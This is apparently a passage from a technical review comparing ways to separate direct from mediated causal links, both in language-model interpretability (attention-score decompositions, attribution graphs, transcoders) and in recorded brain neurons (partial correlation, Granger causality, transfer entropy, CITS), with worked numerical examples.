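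The researchers tested edges by subtracting what the sender had written along the kept directions. They did this either at the receiver's input, where only the receiver loses the signal, or at the sender's output, where every later component can respond. Removing the signal lowered the logit difference for almost every edge tested, and doubling the signal generally raised it. They also compared these changes with changes along random directions the receiver was not using.

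These changes are much smaller than those made in most patching. The altered residual stream usually had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original (1 means the same direction), and its length changed by less than 1 percent. This reduces the risk of putting the model into a state it would never normally reach, and makes layer normalisation a minor issue for these edges.

### From scores to attention weights

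A sender can contribute a lot to a score without affecting attention. If it adds 5 to the score of every token, softmax produces the same weights as before. So explaining why a head attended to "Mary" requires explaining why "Mary" scored higher than the other tokens.

Franco and Crovella (2025) take this comparison into account in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. When a head attends to a token, they look for the smallest set of senders and directions such that the head would not have attended to that token if the senders had not written along those directions. Softmax makes this hard to calculate, so they use a linear substitute called "relative attention". Their poster on the same work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines it as the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

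A token can receive more than an equal share of the attention only if its relative attention is positive, so reducing relative attention to zero guarantees that the token gets no more than an equal share. This guarantee applies only to one head with an edited input and does not extend to the model's answer.

The substitute can also make irrelevant senders look important. Suppose two tokens both score 4 and a third scores −10, so the first two share nearly all the attention. If a sender lowers the third score to −20, the first token's relative attention rises from 7 to 12, but its attention weight stays at about 50 percent.

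In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) replaced the substitute with the actual attention weight. Their method, ACC++, works as follows on the query side.

1. Choose a head and a token to which it attends strongly.
2. Split the residual stream at the query token into the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers.
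3. Split each of these outputs along the head's singular directions. In layer 9 of GPT-2 small, 118 senders and 64 directions give 7,552 candidate signals. Their contributions add up exactly to the head's scores for every token.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients along a path that scales all the scores up from zero.
5. Remove candidates in that order until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges.

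On the key side, the method removes a candidate sender's signal from all the competing tokens at once, so a sender that raises every score equally gets no credit.

This shrank the average circuit for name completion from 639 edges to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Google's Gemma-2 2B. Most of the signals use a single direction. However, removing candidates one by one in a fixed order does not guarantee the smallest possible set, and the number of edges depends on the threshold.

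### One task, different signals

ACC++ needs no counterfactual prompt and no averaging, so it produces a separate circuit for each prompt. Franco and colleagues compared these circuits across 15 sentence templates and both orders of the first two names. They counted two edges as the same only if they also used the same singular direction.

GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clear groups, one for each order of the names. The circuits in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, formed smaller groups based on the wording of the sentence. Those in mGPT, a multilingual model, grouped first by name order and then by language.

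Both name orders used much of the same GPT-2 circuit, but Name Mover 9.9 received very different query-side signals. The signals seemed to mark the correct name as the second item in a pair when it came second, and to track more general features of the sentence's structure when it came first. A language model generated these descriptions from text on which each signal was strong. Only 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small, and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B, had a description that passed a statistical test, and the researchers call the interpretations suggestive.

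The signals to 9.9 in the two groups had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. The same channel could be carrying opposite values for the two positions. Merullo and colleagues had already found this in the S-Inhibition heads, where one end of a single direction makes 9.9 avoid the first name and the other end makes it avoid the second. But a reversed sign can't by itself explain the two groups, because the grouping ignored sign and counted only which edges and directions appeared. An average over both name orders, like the one in the original circuit study, can therefore combine connections that the model rarely uses together.

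### How far "direct by construction" holds

Franco and Crovella write that each edge in the 2024 graph is, by construction, a direct causal effect of one head on another's attention score. The arithmetic supports this if the divisor in layer normalisation is held fixed. Subtracting a sender's signal from the receiver's input leaves every other component unchanged, so any change in the score is direct. This definition of "direct" is in one way stricter than that of the original path patching, which allowed influence to pass through MLP layers. Here, anything an MLP layer writes counts as that layer's own output. ACC++ does not trace which earlier components caused an MLP layer to write its signal, so its graphs omit part of any route that runs from one head to another through an MLP layer.

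We can infer little about a signal's effect on the model's answer from its direct effect on a head's attention score. Name Mover 9.6 is the clearest case. Removing signals at its input lowered its attention scores, as expected, so the edges into it are real, but the model's answers improved. This agrees with the later finding by Vaidvanathan and colleagues that corrupting 9.6 improves the answer on average. Removing the same signals at the senders' outputs, so that other heads lost them too, made the answers worse.

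An edge also does not show where a signal originated. Suppose sender A writes (2, 0), and a later head B copies this and writes (3, 0). A receiver that reads the first entry gets 2 from A and 3 from B, and both edges are direct, but removing A would remove both contributions. A component in between can also erase A's signal by writing (−2, 0) in response to it. The decomposition then gives A a positive contribution and the other component an equal negative one, although A has no total effect on the receiver. In Franco and Crovella's tests, the effects of removing edges often added up when the edges were on parallel routes, but often did not when they were in series.

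Tracing B's attention backwards may not lead to A, because B's queries and keys determine where it attends, and A may instead affect B's values, which determine what it copies. In the name-completion circuit, the Duplicate Token and Induction heads influence the S-Inhibition heads mainly through values. A graph built only from attention scores can include these heads if they also affect the S-Inhibition heads' keys, but it leaves out their main connection.

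In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trace queries, keys and values together from one run, including through MLP layers. Their method, UNPACK, starts from a chosen head, divides credit among earlier components in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this step back to the embeddings. On 100 name-completion prompts, it recovered the three main kinds of link in the circuit. For the S-Inhibition heads' values, the median rank was 1 for the best-placed Duplicate Token head and 2 for the best-placed Induction head. These ranks exclude heads in layer 0 and apply only to the input that patching had already identified. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings depend on knowing which input to examine. They also note that a single run shows what the model computed, but not what it would have computed if a sender had changed.

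## Direct links between features in attribution graphs

Most methods for tracing attention scores treat an MLP layer as a single sender and do not trace what caused its output. Attribution graphs instead break the MLP layers into features with linear links between them, but take the attention weights as given. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced these graphs at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

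### Replacing the MLP layers

A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP layer by predicting the layer's output from its input. It uses a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers, and Ameisen and colleagues extended the method with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

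A feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it reads, and one decoder vector for each layer it writes to. The feature's pre-activation is the product of its encoder vector and the residual stream. The JumpReLU function turns the pre-activation into the activation by leaving it unchanged above a threshold and setting it to zero below. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

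Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder changes the model a great deal. In an 18-layer research model, the version with the best transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, all of which the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local replacement model" for each prompt. They add an error term to each predicted MLP output so that it matches the real one, and freeze the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation at their values from the original run.

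Every activation and logit now matches the original exactly on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because the error terms absorb whatever it fails to capture (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026).

### The weight of one edge

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. With attention and normalisation frozen, everything between two features is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

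A(s→t) = a_s Σ_ℓ d_ℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_ℓ is the source's decoder vector for writing to layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's. The matrix J_ℓ adds up all the routes from layer ℓ to the target that use only the residual stream and attention heads. Each head on a route multiplies the signal by its frozen attention weight and by its value and output matrices.

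Suppose the source feature is in layer 1 at "Dallas", the target feature is in layer 3 at the last token, and the residual stream has two entries. For each unit of activation, the source writes (1, 0) through layer 1 and (1, 1) through layer 2, for a total of (2, 1). One head in layer 3 attends from the last token to "Dallas" with weight 0.5. It doubles the first entry and drops the second, so it delivers 0.5 × (4, 0) = (2, 0). If the target's encoder vector is (0.6, 0.8), each unit of source activation adds 1.2 to the target's pre-activation. With a source activation of 3, the edge weight is 3.6.

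The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation (apart from any constant), but its activation is not linear in those weights. If the edge from one source has weight 3.6 and the target's other edges sum to 1.4, the target's pre-activation is 5. With a JumpReLU threshold of 2, removing the source leaves a pre-activation of 1.4, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls from 5 to 0 instead of to 1.4.

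An edge weight describes what a sender adds to a receiver's input, compared with adding nothing. Unlike the scores from edge attribution patching, it does not depend on whether the receiver affects the answer. The graph leaves out inactive features, so it does not show when one feature has switched another off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features, and Ameisen and colleagues could find such links only by comparing prompts about known and unknown names.

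When two features are at the same token, part of the edge between them doesn't pass through any attention head. This part is the source feature's activation times a virtual weight. The virtual weight is the dot product of the source's summed decoder vectors and the target's encoder vector, so it is the same on every prompt. Ranking links by virtual weight alone worked badly because many of the largest weights join features that are never active together in the data. Ameisen and colleagues got more interpretable lists by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. But this makes the ranking depend heavily on correlations, and some links with tiny virtual weights rose to the top.

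### Summing over longer paths

A source can also influence a target through other features. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide the weights entering each node by their sum, so that each node's inputs total 1. Call the resulting matrix A. The entries of A² give the strength of all two-step paths, those of A³ all three-step paths, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

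B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because every edge leads forward in the network.

Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3 from the embedding of "Dallas" and 1 from an error node, while the logit for "Austin" receives 4 from "Texas" and 1 directly from "Dallas". Dividing each input by the total for its target gives "Dallas" 0.75 of the input to "Texas". It also gives "Texas" 0.8 of the input to "Austin" and "Dallas" the other 0.2. The total influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, of which 0.6 passes through "Texas". The error node has the remaining 0.2.

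The pruning algorithm uses these influence scores. By default, it keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, recomputes the scores, and keeps the edges that account for about 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and leaves about one edge in 500. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, calls the result an analyst's choice, since other thresholds leave different edges.

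Because the influence score uses absolute values, it can be high for a node whose removal would not change the output. If the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the example were −3 instead of 1, removing "Dallas" would cut the contribution of "Texas" from 4 to 1 and also remove the −3, leaving the logit unchanged. But the influence score of "Dallas" would be 3/7 + 4/7 × 0.75, or 0.86, which is higher than before. The score is useful for finding nodes that carry a lot of signal, but it does not estimate their total effect.

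Influence scores predict real effects fairly well on average. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and recorded how downstream features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence scores was 0.72. Influence predicted effects on the output better than direct edge weights did.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out the state first, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

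The researchers grouped the features in the pruned graph by hand, using the texts on which each feature is active. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features for saying the name of a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both promote "say Austin". They conclude that the model does take two steps here, but also uses a shortcut that skips the state.

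They then tested the diagram on the original model by setting one group at a time to a negative multiple of its activation.

| Intervention | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall, "say a capital" barely changes | Other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" fall, "Texas" barely changes | – |
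| Inhibit "say a capital" | – | Words that are not capitals |
| Inhibit "Texas", activate "California" | – | "Sacramento" |

The "California" features come from the graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The swap is the best evidence for the middle step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not by itself explain the answer "Sacramento".

These tests provide less evidence about the individual direct edges. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, so the researchers choose a last layer for the intervention and hold the MLP outputs up to that layer at precomputed values. If attention is also frozen, any target feature within that range changes by the amount the graph predicts, because the intervention repeats the graph's calculation. Ameisen and colleagues say that such a test confirms the direct effect "for free" and that the real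 question is whether the later effects follow. Those effects can fail to match the prediction, as in a graph for 36 + 59. Inhibiting the features for a final 6 made the model answer 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit, but inhibiting the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same logic suggests.

The researchers also choose the strength of their interventions by trial and error. Setting features to zero often has too little effect on the answer, so they use negative values, and they usually pick the last layer that gives the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from the successful cases, and estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

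### Links that run through attention heads

Every edge between features at different tokens runs through at least one attention head. Heads are not nodes in the graph, so such an edge counts as direct even if the signal passed through several heads in a row. The same link would count as mediated in a study that treats heads as components.

It is hard to divide an edge among the heads that carry it because there are so many possible routes. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal crossing five layers can pass through one of the 12 heads or skip them all at each layer. That gives 13⁵, or 371,293 routes, before counting the different tokens at which the signal might stop.

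An attribution graph built with frozen attention also omits why heads attend where they do. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to the output "Sally", which show that the model copied the name. It doesn't show that the head found the right word to copy because "Aunt" came before it.

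An attribution graph would also miss a link in the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, where the S-Inhibition heads work by changing the queries of the Name Movers. With the Name Movers' attention frozen, the graph has no path for this influence, although removing the S-Inhibition heads almost destroys the model's performance. Ameisen and colleagues also froze attention in their intervention tests, so those tests could not have exposed a missing link of this kind.

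### Which pairs of features draw a head's attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. A head's attention score is a product of two residual streams, and the previous section split it over the components that wrote to them. Kamath and colleagues split it over pairs of features:

score = Σ_f Σ_g a_f a_g (v_fᵀ W_QK v_g) + terms for biases and errors

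The sum runs over pairs of features, with f at the attending token and g at the attended token. Each feature has an activation a and a direction v in the residual stream, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The terms of the sum are called query-key attributions.

To connect these terms to the graph, they also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge:

contribution of head h = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention weight

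where V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices. This requires edges that cross only one layer. They therefore replaced the transcoder features with sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream at every layer, and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Longer chains of heads then appear as chains of edges.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges into the output. Their attention scores depend largely on features at "Sally" that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed those features from the keys of the most important 3 to 10 percent of heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of the rest, probably because those heads otherwise compensate.

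Another example shows how much a graph without heads can leave out. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the color is red. In both cases, features at "banana" feed the features that decide the answer, and differences between the source features do not explain the different answers. However, one set of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another set does so when it does not. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the queries of these heads reduced the attention of the first set, increased that of the second, and changed the answer to "No".

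Query-key attributions explain an attention score but, unlike ACC++, don't account for the competition between tokens that softmax creates. Kamath and colleagues have to look for inhibiting pairs by hand. Error terms also remain a problem. On a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes hid most of what produces that feature.

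### Derivatives through one MLP layer

Giving up transcoders has a price, because an edge between residual-stream features can pass through an MLP layer and is then no longer linear. Its weight is a gradient, which may be a poor guide to large changes. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how serious this is for a single layer. They trained one autoencoder on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, and defined the link between an input feature j and an output feature i as a derivative:

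J_ij = ∂(output feature i) / ∂(input feature j)

Training also penalised the sum of the absolute derivatives, so that each output feature would depend on few input features. Only 32 input features and 32 output features are active for any token, which leaves 1,024 derivatives to calculate instead of about a billion. Training the pair took about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

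In a test on one layer of Pythia-410m, a small language model, input features were lowered by 1, a large change given a median activation of 2.5. For 97.7 percent of 10 million pairs of input and output features, the derivative of the output feature with respect to the input feature almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output. This is encouraging, but training pushes most derivatives towards zero, so many of these pairs may have no link to predict.

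The derivatives were much sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, but Bleher's links between neurons formed a similar number of groups in both. The method covers only one MLP layer at a time, so it cannot separate direct from mediated links across a whole model.

### How closely the graphs match the model

Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. It is 0.8 in the small "Dallas" example. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that does not come directly from error nodes, so it still counts inputs from features that themselves depend on error nodes. For one prompt in the 18-layer model, the cross-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, compared with 0.37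 and 0.78 for a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace ends when it reaches one. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace what had activated its refusal features.

A better test is to make the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model and compare the effects. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. They differed more in subsequent layers, especially in size, so the graphs are more reliable for links between nearby layers than for long chains.

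Researchers have since built such graphs for other models, helped by code that Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies per-layer transcoders to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that accepts both images and text.

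*DifFRACT* (2026) runs a harder test on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. On 512 prompts, it replaces all 32 MLPs that the study covers with transcoders and adds no error terms. The resulting images showed qualitatively the same content as the originals, though they were not identical. This is good evidence that the transcoders preserve what the model needs, but two networks can produce similar images by different steps.

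Parekh tested graphs for Gemma-2-2B by taking the features that survived several pruning settings and patching in their values from a prompt with a different answer. Across 20 prompts, this moved the output towards the other answer by an average of 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random features from the graph and only 1.6 for features with matching influence scores. The surviving features clearly affect the output, but the small effect of the matched features is a reason not to rely on influence scores alone.

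### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips

A cross-layer transcoder can make a mediated link look direct. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with per-layer transcoders contained a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph replaced them all with features in layer 1, because one early feature can write directly to the outputs of all the later MLP layers. If the per-layer graph is right, this influence is mediated, and holding the intermediate MLP layers fixed in the real model would remove much of it.

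Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to break off because a feature is missing. On a similar prompt about capitals, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. But the per-layer graph for Copenhagen showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this reinforcement.

The penalty on active features encourages such shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues used a penalty of λ tanh(c‖W‖a) for each feature, where a is its activation, ‖W‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined together, and λ and c are constants. Suppose that ca = 1. Two features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total penalty of 2λ tanh(1) ≈ 1.52λ. A single feature that writes both vectors has a combined length of √2 and a penalty of λ tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89λ. If one early feature can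 predict both outputs, training favours it even when the model computes the second output from the first.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the problem in a small model that computes logical operations and whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of single steps that matched the model's behaviour. Common sparsity penalties could encourage this.

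Checking outputs on more inputs would not necessarily reveal such a rewrite. In an online discussion of faithfulness, Georg Lange gives the example of two programs that multiply correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They give the same output for every input but take different steps. To check whether an edge is direct, a researcher can build a per-layer graph for the same prompt and look for a chain in place of the edge. The per-layer graph usually leaves more of the computation to error nodes, so finding no chain would not prove that the edge is direct.

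## Separating direct from indirect links in recorded brain neurons

Neuroscientists can record hundreds of neurons at once, but they cannot set most of them to chosen values or hold the others fixed, as researchers can with language models. They instead test whether the activity of two neurons remains statistically related after accounting for the other recorded neurons.

Brain neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Physically, a direct connection between two neurons is a synapse, a contact point where one neuron's spikes affect the other. The review *Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays* distinguishes synaptic wiring from functional connectivity, which is statistical dependence between spike trains, and from effective connectivity, which is the directed influence of one neuron on another. Recorded spikes provide evidence about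 functional and effective connectivity but do not directly reveal synapses.

### Four conditional measures

*Partial correlation.* For many neurons, the quickest way to calculate partial correlations is to invert the covariance matrix. If P is the inverse, the partial correlation of neurons i and j given all the others is

ρ = −P_ij / √(P_ii P_jj)

For the chain from A through B to C in the first section, the covariance matrix has the rows (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 3). Its inverse has the rows (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). The covariance of A and C is 1, but their entry in the inverse is 0, so their partial correlation is 0. Adding the direct link of 0.5 from A to C changes that entry to −0.5 and P_AA to 2.25, so the partial correlation becomes 0.5/√2.25 = 1/3, as before.

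A partial correlation of zero rules out any remaining relation between two neurons only if the variables are jointly Gaussian. Partial correlation also doesn't show which neuron influences the other. Because it conditions on every other neuron, it includes any that both neurons influence, and this can make unrelated neurons look connected.

*Conditional mutual information* does not assume a linear relation:

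I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z)

The conditional mutual information I is how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y, measured by the entropy H, when Z is already known. It is zero only if X and Y are independent given Z. Suppose X and Z each fire half the time, independently, and Y fires when exactly one of them does. The correlation and partial correlation between X and Y are then both 0, but their conditional mutual information given Z is 1 bit, because X and Z together determine Y.

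*Granger causality* uses the order of events. X "Granger-causes" Y if X's past improves a prediction of Y that already uses Y's own past. The usual version fits two linear models and compares their errors:

G = ln(error variance without X's past / error variance with X's past)

*Transfer entropy* makes the same comparison using conditional mutual information:

T = I(Y now; X's past | Y's past)

Transfer entropy (T) can detect nonlinear influence, but estimating it takes more data than estimating Granger causality (G). For Gaussian variables the two measures are equivalent, as Novelli, Atay and colleagues (2020) note in *Deriving pairwise transfer entropy from network structure and motifs*, and T is half of G.

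### Why pairwise versions report mediated links

Granger causality and transfer entropy are pairwise in their basic form, so they leave out every neuron except X and Y. Suppose A varies at random with variance 1, B copies A one step later, and C copies B one step after that, with each copy adding noise of variance 1. C's own past doesn't help predict it, so the error variance is 3 without A's past and 2 with it. G is therefore ln(3/2), or about 0.41, and the pairwise analysis shows a link from A to C. If both models also include B's past, the error variance is 1 with or without A's past, and G is 0.

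Recording one more neuron can therefore change the result. *On directed information theory and Granger causality graphs* (Amblard and Michel, 2018) gives an example with three signals in a loop, where x drives y, y drives z and z drives x. The pairwise test finds that y Granger-causes x, but the link disappears once z is included.

Wollstadt, Meyer and Wibral (2015), in *A Graph Algorithmic Approach to Separate Direct from Indirect Neural Interactions*, give a real example from a turtle's brain. Pairwise transfer entropy showed links from flashes of light to the retina, from the retina to the optic tectum (a visual area), and from the light straight to the tectum. Light can only reach the tectum through the eye, so the apparent direct link must be indirect. Its delay was within about 5 percent of the sum of the other two delays.

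Wollstadt and colleagues turned this into a method that flags any link whose delay matches the total delay along another route. It needs less data than conditioning on every neuron, but it can remove a real link that happens to have the same delay as another route, and it cannot check routes through unrecorded neurons.

A pairwise score does not reliably measure a connection's strength. Novelli and colleagues showed that, in a linear model, transfer entropy over a link rises with the number of inputs to the sender and falls with the number of other inputs to the receiver. Shared inputs and other routes between the two neurons also change it.

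### Lagged tests on mouse neurons

*CITS* (Biswas, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that tests conditional dependence across time lags. The method treats each neuron at each time step as a separate variable and assumes that activity depends on at most τ earlier steps.

1. Cut the recording into windows of 2τ + 1 steps and treat each window as one sample.
2. Draw a possible edge from every neuron at each of the preceding τ steps to every neuron at the window's last step. The method can also test links within one step.
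3. For each edge, look for a set of other variables in the window that makes its two ends independent. If there is one, delete the edge.
4. Merge the time steps, so that neuron u links to neuron v if an edge remains at any lag.

Step 3 avoids the problem with shared effects. If A and C both drive B but are otherwise unrelated, they are independent without conditioning on any other variable, so the method deletes the edge between them. But it also deletes an edge when the test is too weak to detect a real dependence.

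In simulations, each method's score was the share of true edges it found minus the share of absent edges it wrongly reported. For a linear network of four neurons with a common cause and a common effect, CITS scored 99 percent and Granger causality with all four neurons scored 39 percent. In a recurrent network, where activity feeds back, an older method scored 81.3 percent and CITS scored 77.8 percent.

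Biswas and colleagues then applied CITS to a public recording of 555 neurons in one mouse. They kept the 68 most active neurons, counted spikes in 10-millisecond bins and smoothed the counts with a 16-millisecond kernel. Each trial lasted 7.5 seconds, so a trial would provide only 250 windows even with τ = 1.

For natural scenes, 79 links appeared in over 80 percent of trials, compared with 52 for striped gratings and 5 for small striped patches. The researchers attribute the difference to the complexity of the images, but the number of active neurons may explain part of it. The paper lists four counts of active neurons for the three kinds of image. If the first three (54, 43 and 19) are for natural scenes, gratings and patches, in that order, these links make up 2.8, 2.9 and 1.5 percent of the possible links.

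Two examples show how the method treats correlated neurons. Neurons 105 and 247 have a correlation of 0.435, but CITS infers no link between them, only a link from neuron 125 to each. Conditioning on neuron 125 reduces the correlation to between 0.06 and 0.08. Neurons 106 and 109 have a correlation of 0.523, which falls to 0.068 after conditioning on two shared parents. (One is neuron 118. The text gives the other as 102, but the figure caption gives 105.)

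These examples test only whether the data are consistent with the inferred graph, not whether the graph matches the true wiring. CITS deletes an edge when it finds variables that make the two neurons conditionally independent, so we should expect a low conditional correlation between them in the same recording. A chain from 105 through 125 to 247 would also produce a low value, and only the time order is evidence against it. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that their links need not be synapses and may reflect shared inputs.

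### Checking the measures against known wiring

Researchers can test connectivity measures on simulated networks because they know every connection. In *Reconfiguring motor circuits for a joint manual and BCI task*, Lansdell, Milovanovic and colleagues (2017) compared covariance, two kinds of Granger causality and transfer entropy on 30 simulated neurons that all received the same rhythmic input. Transfer entropy distinguished connected from unconnected pairs best, although it used only two neurons at a time and both Granger measures used all 30. A measure can therefore rank true links well without removing mediated ones. The researchers say that none of the four measures can separate direct links from hidden inputs.

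Shorten, Priesemann and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons using a continuous-time estimator*, tested a conditional version of transfer entropy on networks of 50 simulated neurons, each with five inputs. For each receiver, the algorithm repeatedly adds the sender that provides the most information beyond what the already chosen senders provide, and stops when no other sender adds a significant amount. In networks with little synchrony, 3,000 spikes from the receiver were enough to recover the wiring almost perfectly.

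The algorithm missed more inhibitory connections when the network was more synchronous. An inhibitory neuron makes its target less likely to fire, but when the whole network fires together, their activity can be positively correlated. The inhibition then shows up only after conditioning on the target's excitatory inputs. Few of the links the algorithm reported were false, whereas the pairwise version could not find most true links without adding many false ones.

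A common alternative, the generalised linear model, predicts each neuron's firing from a weighted sum of other neurons' recent spikes. In the most synchronous network, this model detected almost half of the 2,450 possible links, although only 250 existed, so roughly 80 percent or more of the links it detected were false. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* reports much better results with a similar model, which misclassified less than 1 percent of the possible connections among 1,000 simulated neurons under ideal conditions.

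### Errors that more data cannot remove

In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Das and Fiete (2020) found that even sophisticated methods tend to infer links between unconnected neurons whose activity is strongly correlated. This happens even with unlimited data from every neuron in the circuit. The errors arise because the statistical model doesn't match how the neurons behave, and some mismatch is inevitable with real neurons.

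Researchers simulated neurons in a ring, with the same pattern of connections around each neuron, and varied the strength of all the connections together. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), the strengths ranged from weak, as is typical of sensory circuits, to strong, as is typical of memory circuits. When the connections were strong, patterns of activity emerged across the ring, and many methods made the same kind of error.

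A simpler example shows why strong correlations make a mismatch worse. Let B be a standard Gaussian variable that drives both A and C, each of which equals B + 0.3(B² − 1) plus its own independent noise. A researcher who assumes a linear relation removes B's linear effect but leaves the curved term, which has a variance of 0.18, in both neurons. If each noise term has a variance of 1, A and C have a correlation of 0.54 and a partial correlation of 0.18/1.18, or 0.15. If the noise variance is only 0.05, the correlation rises to 0.96 and the same modeling mistake produces a partial correlation of 0.18/0.23, or 0.78, which is about five times as large.

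Das and Fiete propose suppressing the circuit's activity with a simple input and recording shortly afterwards, while the circuit is far from its usual state. According to Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020), this could reduce the errors without controlling neurons individually. With enough such data, a simple correlation might outperform sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. In their 2019 preprint, they also suggest injecting strong noise. Both proposals replace the circuit's normal activity, so they may reveal its wiring without showing which connections matter during that activity.

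### Unrecorded common input

A mouse's brain has tens of millions of neurons, so recording 555 of them misses nearly all the neurons that could be common causes. Biswas and colleagues prove that CITS can recover the right links despite hidden neurons, but only under strict conditions: activity must depend on just one earlier time step, no neuron may affect another within a step, and the dependencies among the recorded neurons must match the links among them.

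A hidden neuron whose activity persists can violate the last condition. Suppose its activity has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 from one step to the next, and it drives both u and v one step later. If u and v each add independent noise with a variance of 1, u's activity has a correlation of 0.4 with v's activity one step later. Conditioning on v's own previous activity reduces this only to 0.25, so a lagged test may find a link from u to v or, equally, from v to u, though neither affects the other.

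*Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* finds that unrecorded activity with this kind of persistence causes systematic errors in estimated connections, and that the errors are worse in strongly coupled networks.

The stimulus is also a common cause of the neurons' activity. Biswas and colleagues excluded full-screen flashes because the flashes make neurons across the brain fire almost together, but natural scenes also drive many neurons at once. The electrodes in Lansdell and colleagues' monkey recordings were 0.4 millimetres apart. Synapses between the recorded neurons are therefore unlikely, and every measured link may have run through unrecorded neurons.

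### Sampling slower than transmission

A signal can cross a synapse in a few milliseconds, less than the 10-millisecond bins in the mouse study. Suppose A excites B after 2 milliseconds and B excites C after another 2. In 60 percent of cases, all three spikes fall in the same bin, so their order is lost. Amblard and Michel represent dependence within a time step as an undirected edge.

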